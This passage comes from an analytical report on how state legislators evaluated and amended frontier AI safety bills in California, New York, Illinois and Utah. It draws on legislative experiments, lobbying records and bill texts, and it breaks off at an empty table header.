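The experiment counted clicking on a link, signing up for the webinar or attending it as engagement. An aide who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest has shown interest in AI, but may not have learned anything that would help with a bill. The experiment still suggests that a sponsor with one good story can get as much attention as an engineer with a fact sheet. That is a problem for supporters of frontier bills, who in 2025 had no victim like Williams to describe.

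Offices in more professional legislatures responded more to the email, probably because they have staff to read it. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most. But offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also responded more, so unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't seem to discourage legislators.

### What a briefing changes

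In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) met legislators in person and recorded what they did afterwards. He worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus, a bipartisan group of members in a part-time state legislature that he does not name. Seventy-six members of the lower house, about three-quarters of the chamber, took part. For each member, Zelizer drew four of 16 veterans' bills at random and explained them in a short meeting, with a one-page report on each bill's purpose, cost and changes to existing law. He left out what lobbyists and party leaders thought.

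This gave 1,216 pairs of a member and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Members cosponsored (publicly added their names to) 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The 5.4 percentage point difference is large compared with the 8.1% rate without a briefing, but it comes to only about 16 extra cosponsorships from 304 briefings.

It may seem odd that neutral information increased support. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, explains it with a simple model of how a member values a bill:

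expected value = −(expected gap)² − uncertainty

The gap is the distance between what the member wants and what the bill would do, and uncertainty is the variance of the member's guesses about its effect. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and a member who wants 0.5 thinks a bill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The member expects 0.6, so the gap lowers the bill's value by 0.1² = 0.01. The uncertainty lowers it by another 0.6² ÷ 12 = 0.03, for a total value of −0.04. If a briefing shows that the bill is at 0.6, its value rises to −0.01, even though the member has learned nothing favourable about it. If the briefing shows 0.8 instead, the value falls to −0.09.

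A briefing therefore tends to raise support for whatever bill it covers, unless it reveals something bad about the bill. The rise in cosponsorship shows that members lacked information, but they may not have used what they learned to tell good bills from bad ones.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill, and Zelizer's briefing was critical of it. About 76% of the members he briefed on this bill voted for it, compared with about 93% of those he didn't brief. These percentages fit 16 of 21 briefed members and 51 of 55 unbriefed ones, so the effect amounts to three or four votes. Zelizer cautions that he singled out this bill after the fact and that it may not be typical.

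He still finds the result reassuring, because at least once legislators backed away from a bill after learning of its flaws. But the chamber had already removed the error before the floor vote, so the briefed members were withholding support from a corrected text. They remembered the warning, and some may not have checked whether it still applied. Opponents of a frontier AI bill could benefit from the same habit if they criticize an early draft and legislators still rely on that criticism after the draft is revised.

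The briefings mainly influenced members who had often cosponsored the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on those who rarely had. A briefing on a frontier AI bill would probably sway legislators already inclined to support its sponsor more than the sceptics whose votes the sponsor needs.

### Following a colleague

Members can also save time by cue-taking, which means following a better-informed colleague. In the legislature Zelizer studied, most members shared office suites with people they had chosen, often friends, so he could check whether briefing one member changed what an officemate did. He repeated the experiment with new bills the following year and combined the results.

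Briefing a legislator raised that legislator's likelihood of cosponsoring by 4.5 percentage points and an officemate's by 3.5. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, describes this as eight officemates persuaded for every ten legislators persuaded directly. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he gave a lower ratio of about 60%.

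Neither figure is precise. The 95% range for the effect on officemates runs from about 0.4 to 6.6 points. The yearly estimates in the supplementary material are zero for the first year and 6.4 points for the second. Legislators probably took cues from their officemates, but this experiment can't reliably measure how much.

| Who received the briefing | Effect on cosponsorship of bills that failed in committee | Effect on cosponsorship of bills that reached the floor |
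|---|---|---|
| The member only | 5.2 points | 3.4 points |
| An officemate only | 0.3 points | 8.6 points |
| Both | 9.5 points | 13.9 points |

Members apparently followed their officemates only on bills that reached the floor, which fits the timing of their responses. Zelizer gave his briefings between weeks five and eight of a session of about 14 weeks, and officemates began to respond around week ten or even week 12. Legislators who learn of a fault in a bill that late have little time to amend it.

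Members of Congress have far more staff than state legislators, but they also take cues from colleagues. In *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, Fong (2020) studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else had changed. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. The effect was larger across parties than within them, partly because members of the same party already agreed so often. Fong told the Niskanen Center that cues from committee members might decide between 5% and 30% of all roll-call votes.

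These results suggest that Wiener and Bores could pass their bills even if most members didn't understand the subject. If colleagues trust a specialist sponsor, the sponsor's knowledge can affect many votes. But neither Zelizer nor Fong tested whether members were less likely to follow a colleague who was wrong. A sponsor who misunderstood compute thresholds could presumably pass on the mistake just as easily.

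Zelizer expects much smaller effects on prominent, contested bills, because members already hear about them from voters and party leaders. Those groups put little pressure on members over veterans' scholarships but a great deal over the frontier bills in California and New York. Republicans in Utah also had to consider a White House letter opposing HB 286.

### Unwelcome evidence

In a national survey, state and local policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence, whether or not it suited their side (Lee 2021, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*). Lee presented established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats. The shift appeared both when he compared officials with one another and when he compared the same officials' views before and after they saw the evidence.

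This is encouraging, but a legislator who changes a vote may lose donors or allies, a risk officials don't face when they change a survey answer. Lee also used findings that experts had already settled. Experts have no comparable agreement on how likely a frontier model is to contribute to a disaster, so legislators who are willing to follow them still have to decide which ones to follow.

### Lobbying on the frontier bills

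Lobbyists also supply information, though they choose which facts to share. Outside information sometimes strengthens a bill. According to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), SB 1047's authors expanded its whistleblower protections after an Assembly committee recommended it in June 2024. Shortly before, workers at Google and OpenAI had written a public letter, and Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. A committee could assess that evidence without understanding machine learning.

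Most of the well-funded pressure was against SB 1047. Local News Matters also quotes letters to legislators in which Meta warned that the bill would "deter AI innovation" and Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and more than 130 start-up founders wrote that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

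The optimist in the online exchange about legislators' judgement believed that supporters of the New York and California bills had not used high-powered lobbyists. Opponents did hire lobbyists in New York. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites state disclosure records showing that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

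Larger companies also lobbied. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. After the legislature passed the act, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

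California's lobbying reports list the bills a group worked on but not what it spent on each, so they don't directly show how much was spent on lobbying over SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each registered nearly $200,000 in lobbying. The article is about companion chatbots, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the groups' presence in Sacramento. San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener softened SB 53 after industry lobbyists complained that early drafts had too many constraints.

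The sponsors of California's SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, so the optimist's belief that supporters lacked influential lobbyists is at least too strong there. The published figures for New York mostly cover opponents, so they don't show whether supporters had influential lobbyists of their own.

The evidence better supports the optimist's other claim, that legislators already wanted to regulate the large AI companies. Both legislatures passed bills that much richer groups opposed. But the governor then intervened in both states, and the text that became law was milder than what the legislature had first passed. Lobbyists may find a governor a better target than a legislature, since they have to persuade only one person.

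Legislators also respond to voters, so lobbyists try to mobilize them. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer described experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan in which messages from voters made legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill. That is two to three times the effect of his briefings, although the bills and outcomes differed. One of the American Innovators Network's contracts, with the firm J Strategies, included plans for petitions, social media campaigns and the recruitment of people to "champion responsible AI". A legislator's office has to work out whether such messages reflect voters' existing views or what a campaign has asked them to say.

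### Election spending

Opponents of frontier bills have also threatened legislators' careers, mainly through Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. San Francisco Public Press reports that it has more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* cites a New York Times report that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs.

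The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first named target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, says the PAC was spending millions against him. Bores was running for Congress, so the spending did not threaten his seat in the state legislature. But it showed other state legislators that sponsoring a frontier bill could hurt their chances of winning higher office.

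A super PAC can influence many legislators by targeting one of them. If it spread $100 million across the roughly 7,300 state legislators, it would spend less than $14,000 on each and change few races. But a few million dollars aimed at one bill's sponsor can dominate that campaign and discourage other legislators from introducing similar bills. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of bills that legislators decide not to write.

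Supporters of regulation have political committees too. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Most states elect legislators on 3 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether either side's money changed who sits in state legislatures. Even after the elections, a bill sponsor's defeat would be weak evidence of AI money's influence, because voters choose candidates for many other reasons.

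### When credentialed experts disagree

In the debate over SB 1047, two winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, took opposite sides. The Nation (2024) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asking whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". *California ai regulation news stories*, a collection of news items, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on AI at Google, calling the bill "a sensible approach". It also quotes Nancy Pelosi, then a congresswoman from San Francisco, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". A Democratic legislator with no time to read the bill could also take Pelosi's remark as a cue from a senior member of the party.

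A staffer can't settle the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton by comparing their credentials. LeCun worked for a company that opposed the bill. Hinton had left Google, but he had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, so he also had a reputation to protect. Both men probably believed what they said. Knowing their interests helps a staffer guess which way each might be mistaken, but it doesn't show whether either man is wrong.

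The staffer can get further by separating the technical questions from the legal and economic ones. Hinton and LeCun are experts on how AI systems learn and what they might be able to do. Neither has special knowledge of how a California court would read the word "reasonable", or of how many companies would leave the state because of a penalty. LeCun's prediction about the technology industry was mostly a claim about law and economics, so a lawyer or an economist would have been a better person to ask.

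Experts will still disagree on some questions, above all how dangerous future models will be, so a legislator has to decide what to require of developers without knowing which expert is right. Requiring them to publish a safety framework wastes a modest amount of money if LeCun is right, but may give the public some warning if Hinton is. Requiring them to stop releasing certain models would cost much more if LeCun is right, but could prevent much more harm if Hinton is. Experts can help estimate these effects, but the legislator has to choose between them.

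### Judging interested advice

Almost everyone who understands frontier models well works for an AI company, invests in one, or belongs to an AI advocacy group. A legislature that ignored advice from people with a stake in the outcome would have very little expert advice left, so staff need ways to use what these people tell them.

Knowing who funds a source is most useful for counting independent opinions. Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes the American Innovators Network as a coalition of young AI companies and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. A New York legislator might have read the network's memo, heard about the campaign for a veto and seen an advertisement from Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz supported all three, though they would have looked like separate objections. The same caution applies to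 supporters of AI bills, since Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

A respected member, such as a university, can also make a coalition look more independent than it is. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, paid for advertisements against the RAISE Act. A legislator could easily have taken a university's membership to mean that its AI researchers had studied the bill and disliked it. Staff can ask the university whether anyone there has read the bill.

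Advice is easier to check when it includes specific wording. In a memo, the American Innovators Network supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but argued that New York's bills went far beyond that. This statement doesn't tell a drafter which words to change. If a critic instead proposes replacing "reasonable" with a list of required tests, staff can ask another engineer what the list leaves out.

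Specific wording can still weaken a bill, as the late changes to SB 53 show. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that one amendment exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances from the ban on false or misleading statements. This made the duty more workable, because an honest forecast about a new model can turn out wrong. Another amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers could have complied with the original rule, and contractors may see dangerous behaviour that employees miss, so this change mainly reduced what the bill required of developers. A third replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries to the state. That change is harder to judge, since publishing the assessments might help attackers but hiding them prevents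 outsiders from finding errors.

Staff can learn more by watching what critics do after an amendment. After amendments softened SB 1047, Anthropic concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which suggests that at least some of the company's earlier objections were about the text. By contrast, *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane opposing California's approach in favour of "clear, nationwide rules", an objection that no amendment in Sacramento could have met. It may be a good argument about who should regulate AI, but it doesn't bear on whether SB 53 was well written.

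Opponents' acceptance of a bill doesn't show that the bill is good, because they may have accepted it after legislators fixed the errors they pointed out or after legislators removed every duty that would have burdened them. Staff can tell which happened by comparing the first and last versions clause by clause and asking what a developer could now do that the first version would have forbidden. For example, an earlier committee analysis of SB 53 describes a power for the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer. The enacted law leaves changes in the main definitions to the legislature, so a company that falls outside them can remain outside for longer.

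A regulated company's support for a bill is good evidence that the company can comply, but much weaker evidence that the law will change its behaviour. Anthropic supported SB 53, which, according to a California Senate release from Wiener, "codifies these voluntary commitments" made by developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that already keeps such a commitment gains if the law imposes the same cost on its rivals.

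A company's support for a bill is more informative when the bill would require something the company doesn't already do. OpenAI's later support for Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits, is therefore more interesting than support for another transparency law. A staffer can ask a supportive company what it will have to do differently when the law takes effect. If the company can't name anything, the staffer should ask its competitors the same question before deciding that the bill is harmless.

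## How five frontier bills were amended, signed or stopped

Five frontier bills, two in California and one each in New York, Illinois and Utah, have gone far enough through state legislatures to leave a useful record. Four passed both chambers, and three became law. Passage alone is weak evidence that legislators judged well, since members can vote for a sound bill without understanding it. Better evidence would be a member finding a fault that somebody then fixed, or a chamber rejecting a bill because of its contents.

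### California's first attempt

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, it was the first state or federal bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). The bill would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". It would also have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and cloud computing companies to monitor customers who trained large models. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, it would also have required outside audits.

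The shutdown duty worried developers of open models, because they can't switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Critics feared that the cloud rule would lead to surveillance and make companies share business information with competitors. They also expected the fixed compute threshold to go out of date, so that the law would cover routine models and miss small, efficient ones.

SB 1047 was ambitious even by European standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that negotiators of the European Union's AI Act never considered two of the bill's provisions, a mandatory shutdown power and duties on computing providers. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

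The legislature amended the bill during 2024, expanding its whistleblower protections and softening it enough that Anthropic judged its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The New Republic reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Governor Newsom to veto it, complaining that it addressed hypothetical disasters and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener said no members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills before.

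The members of Congress had a point about priorities, but not about how well Wiener had written the bill. A law on catastrophic risk doesn't have to cover deepfakes, and as The New Republic points out, California already had laws on deceptive election content, nonconsensual deepfakes and discrimination in employment.

Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

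### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then requested a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The 24 reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, and Peter Salib, who defended the bill.

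In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill. But they argued that policymakers shouldn't wait for harm before acting, since modelling, simulations and adversarial testing also count as evidence. This answered people who had dismissed SB 1047's risks as hypothetical.

Some of the group's recommendations went into SB 53 almost unchanged. The group called for developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. The group also recommended whistleblower protection, which SB 53 gives only to employees who work on the relevant risks.

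Other recommendations survived in a weaker form. The group wanted a system for reporting harmful events so that governments could learn how models affect people after release. SB 53 requires incident reports, but usually only once somebody has been hurt. The group also wanted policymakers to be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, Wiener's July 2025 version would have let the attorney general adopt a threshold based on cost, test performance or company size. CSIS notes that the attorney general would still have needed a new law to bring in smaller developers. The enacted SB 53 does not let the attorney general adopt a new threshold.

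Outside evaluation, which the group recommended along with legal protection for the evaluators, fared worst. CSIS found that SB 53 gained a requirement for developers to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose to what extent they used one. The July version would also have made them publish risk assessments of models they use internally, which no major developer was doing. The final law instead lets them send the state confidential summaries.

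The New Republic notes that Li runs a $1 billion AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047. That is a good reason to read the recommendations carefully. But the recommendations go further than SB 53 on outside evaluation and adjustable thresholds, so Li's interests can't explain why the legislature dropped those parts.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, even though it covers only the largest models, which was the fault he had named in his veto message. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the compute threshold as of May 2026, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so there may be more. Newsom may have been persuaded by the expert group, which had called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", or he may have been willing to accept a gap in a disclosure law that he wouldn't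 accept in a law that exposed companies to lawsuits. The veto led to a better-informed debate and a milder law, but not to broader coverage.

Some opponents of SB 1047 also opposed its successor, SB 53. CCIA, a technology trade association, signed a letter against SB 53 and still objects to its focus on large developers, according to its paper *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The New Republic reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who had worked on SB 53, for all his documents about the bill. OpenAI also asked Newsom to treat it as compliant because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice.

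### What changed in New York after the vote

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the New York bill. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in July that events in California could influence her before then, and they did. She signed the act in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it.

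| Point | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | At least $100 million spent on training models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10^26 operations |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of disaster is "unreasonable" | No ban |
| Size of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
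| Models that escape control | Not among the listed risks | Listed |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest loss was the ban on dangerous releases, which the negotiators removed. In its letter asking Hochul for a veto and in comments to legislators, CCIA argued that the act would harm the industry. It complained that the bill gave no criteria for an "appropriate" safeguard, and that developers couldn't assess every speculative use by third parties. These objections had some merit, but the negotiators could have kept the ban and listed factors for a court to consider, or told developers which misuse they had to plan for.

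Cutting the penalties did not fix any such problem, because a $10 million fine does not make a rule harder to comply with.

Other changes made the act slightly stronger, including the lower casualty threshold and the addition of models that escape control. Legislators also dropped a clause covering cheaper models that a developer had trained on a larger model's answers, provided the computing power cost at least $5 million. This change is hard to classify. CSIS thinks legislators probably made it because they realized the clause would not cover small, powerful models produced by another technique. That would be a sophisticated reason, but New York's negotiators may simply have copied SB 53, which has no such clause.

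Accounts differ on when New York dropped its audit requirement, which affects who deserves the credit or blame. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed one that was removed in later negotiations. But Phillips-Robins and Singer found no audit or whistleblower duty in the act a month after the legislature passed it, and CCIA found no audit duty that October. CSIS says the original bill had both, and that the audits were dropped because of fierce opposition. The legislature therefore seems to have removed the audits itself, before the bill reached the governor.

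Legislators voted again on the final text, which Hochul signed in March 2026, but a few negotiators had already settled the terms. A member who preferred the original bill could have objected, but that would have meant asking colleagues to break an agreement with the governor.

### How audits got into the Illinois law

Illinois's SB 315 began as a "shell" bill, a placeholder that the state's leaders file so that they can replace the text later. The January 2025 version made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that a Senate committee approved the placeholder by 11 votes to 0 in March 2025. The bill then sat unused for more than a year.

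Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the frontier text on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Legislators therefore had 16 days to consider the bill, and its wording changed several times in the first ten.

Illinois lawmakers had seen the main ideas in SB 315 before. Representative Daniel Didech had proposed a yearly outside audit in a 2025 bill, HB 3506. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3506* (2025) shows that it stalled that April. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) has the same short title as SB 315 and much of the same content. Didech became SB 315's House sponsor, so the audit requirement had a committed supporter in each chamber.

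The first frontier text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required a yearly audit by an independent third party but set no qualifications for the auditor. At a committee hearing on 13 May, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments followed within a week. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all made recommendations or requests.

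A second version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, shows what they changed.

| Point | Text of 11 May | Text of 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Proven competence, including experience of working with experts on frontier model safety |
| Auditor's independence | No detailed rules | No financial interest in the developer, or the reverse, and no payment by result |
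| Auditor's findings | Detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, with any breaches | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | The same, but the developer may limit copying and note-taking or insist on review at its offices |
| State's access to the report | Only redactions that federal law requires | Redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons |

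Curran didn't need to understand machine learning to see that a law shouldn't let just anyone be an auditor. The amendment addressed his concern well, but it also gave the auditor a less exacting question to answer and let developers hide more of the report from the state. Schweikert doesn't report who asked for which change, so we can't tell whether different groups wanted the stronger and weaker provisions.

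The amendment also usefully addressed CCIA's complaint that SB 53 didn't make clear whether a developer remained responsible after an unaffiliated company had substantially modified its model. Under the 19 May text, the original developer is not responsible for the modified version, but the company that modified it is responsible if its own training meets the definition.

The second text also introduced mistakes. The clause on employee reports has a wrong section number that was not in the 11 May text. The emergency agency must now designate an equivalent federal standard even if none qualifies, where the 11 May text used "may". The requirement to file a disclosure statement was added in the same week, and the undefined term "large frontier model" probably came with it. Both texts have a reference number from the Legislative Reference Bureau, the state's drafting office, so professional drafters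 had handled them. The Senate voted two days after the second text appeared.

Industry groups kept opposing the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called them an expensive burden for start-ups with few or no lawyers, though the audit requirement applies only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. His better argument was that Illinois was departing from a framework three states were supposed to share. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The amendments partly addressed her complaint by limiting who could do the work, but a mature auditing profession would take longer to develop.

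Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). He said he did so because Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

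### Why OpenAI supported SB 315

OpenAI had opposed similar bills before. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports that OpenAI described the Illinois law as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the rest. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. After the House vote, another spokesperson praised the bill's clear expectations on safety, transparency and incident reporting, WAND reported.

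These are reasons to support a uniform law, and none is specifically about audits. OpenAI already had to meet most of SB 315's requirements in California and would soon have to in New York, so a similar law in a third state would add little to its obligations. An audit would be a new expense, but large rivals would have to pay for one too. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the law reserves AI regulation to the state, which spares companies separate rules in Chicago and other cities.

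Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework, pass its audit and still release something risky. OpenAI's support therefore suggests that the audits are workable, but not that they are demanding.

### The rival bill in Illinois

OpenAI had also backed a very different bill in the same Senate. Under SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for a disaster caused by its model if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly in causing it and had published a safety protocol and transparency report. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the protection covered deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to European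 Union safety requirements, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI had proposed a similar option in California.

Of the five bills, SB 3444 comes closest to being a weak bill with a powerful supporter, OpenAI. It required developers to publish documents but provided no means of enforcement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that companies would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Policy experts quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) thought the bill was more extreme than anything OpenAI had supported before. OpenAI replied that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

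Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261. Like Utah's HB 286, SB 3261 combined safety plans with child protection. Legislators heard two leading developers disagree about what a good law would contain, which probably helped them, because neither company could claim to speak for the industry.

The Senate never voted on SB 3444. Its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, filed it in February, and the Senate set or extended its deadline four times. On 22 May, the day after SB 315 passed, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, the committee that decides which bills advance. Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315 the following week.

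SB 3312 closely resembled SB 315, but it also ran out of time and went back to the same committee as SB 3444, on the same day and under the same rule. The leadership had chosen one frontier bill to pass and let the others lapse. Senators may have compared the bills and chosen the stronger one, but the record doesn't show whether the leadership rejected SB 3444 for its contents, for lack of votes, or because OpenAI had a second bill it could accept.

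### Utah and the White House letter

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It also covered chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that children could foreseeably access, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent.

On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast, which cites the technology site The Next Web. The bill later died in the Senate.

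Calling the Utah bill "unfixable" doesn't help a drafter, because it rules out any amendment that might meet the objection. Curran's remark about his neighbour, by contrast, pointed to a missing rule, and a week later Illinois had one. The word "unfixable" suggests that the administration objected to Utah regulating frontier developers at all. In December 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS, the order also outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Utah's senators therefore had practical reasons to drop the bill, whatever they thought of its wording.

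The letter may not have been decisive, since many bills run out of time in Utah's 45-day session. But nothing in this account suggests that senators had found a technical fault the House committee missed. Fiefia still won a Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have based their choice on issues other than AI.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and Connecticut

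Three other states have taken up parts of the same model. In Michigan, Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced HB 4668 in June 2025. It would require yearly audits and protect whistleblowers, but would not make incident reports mandatory. CSIS judged a year later that the bill was not close to final approval and that its audits might be dropped, as California's were. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and optional outside evaluation, and was also still at an early stage. Connecticut passed a law, SB 5, after two failed attempts at a comprehensive AI law. According to Engine, SB 5 also covers chatbots, child safety and a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules. Its frontier provisions are much narrower than SB 53's and mainly protect whistleblowers.

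### What the roll calls show

The lopsided votes in Illinois are a poor guide to the quality of a text. The same Senate committee voted 11 to 0 for a placeholder about predatory loans, 13 to 0 for a text that let anyone be an auditor, and 13 to 0 for the corrected version. Members may have approved the faulty text on the understanding that Edly-Allen would fix it, which is a normal way to run a committee, but the vote count doesn't show whether they had noticed the fault.

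The House record is similar. On 27 May alone, the day of the vote, 58 representatives signed on as co-sponsors, nearly half the chamber, including the Democratic speaker, Emanuel Welch, and the Republican leader, Tony McCombie. This looks like cue-taking, since few of them could have studied a long technical bill that had reached the House six days earlier. The only real division came on 25 May, when the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend its rule on advance notice of committee hearings. That vote was about how much time members would have to read, and it may have covered other bills too.

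Unanimous votes would mean more if these chambers often rejected weak AI bills on the floor, but there is little sign that they do. The Illinois legislature passed the 2025 therapy law that Dean Ball considers unworkable. In 2026, the New York Senate passed S 1169, a broad bill on discrimination by AI systems that Engine says follows Colorado's 2024 law. The bill went to the Assembly in June, a month after Colorado repealed and replaced that law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and, a year later, a bill without most of its controversial duties. In 2025 it also passed a bill to limit children's use of chatbots, which Newsom vetoed.

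These comparisons show that the chambers that passed the frontier laws also pass AI bills that are much more contested, so a favourable floor vote doesn't show that a frontier bill is serious. They don't show that legislators were wrong each time, since S 1169 may be better than the law it resembles. SB 315 was part of a package of eight AI bills, and comparing members' speeches and amendments on all eight would reveal more than comparing their votes.

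### Whether the amendments improved the texts

Most of the amendments made the bills easier to comply with but less likely to change how developers handle severe risks.

| Change | Complying | Enforcing | Demands on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
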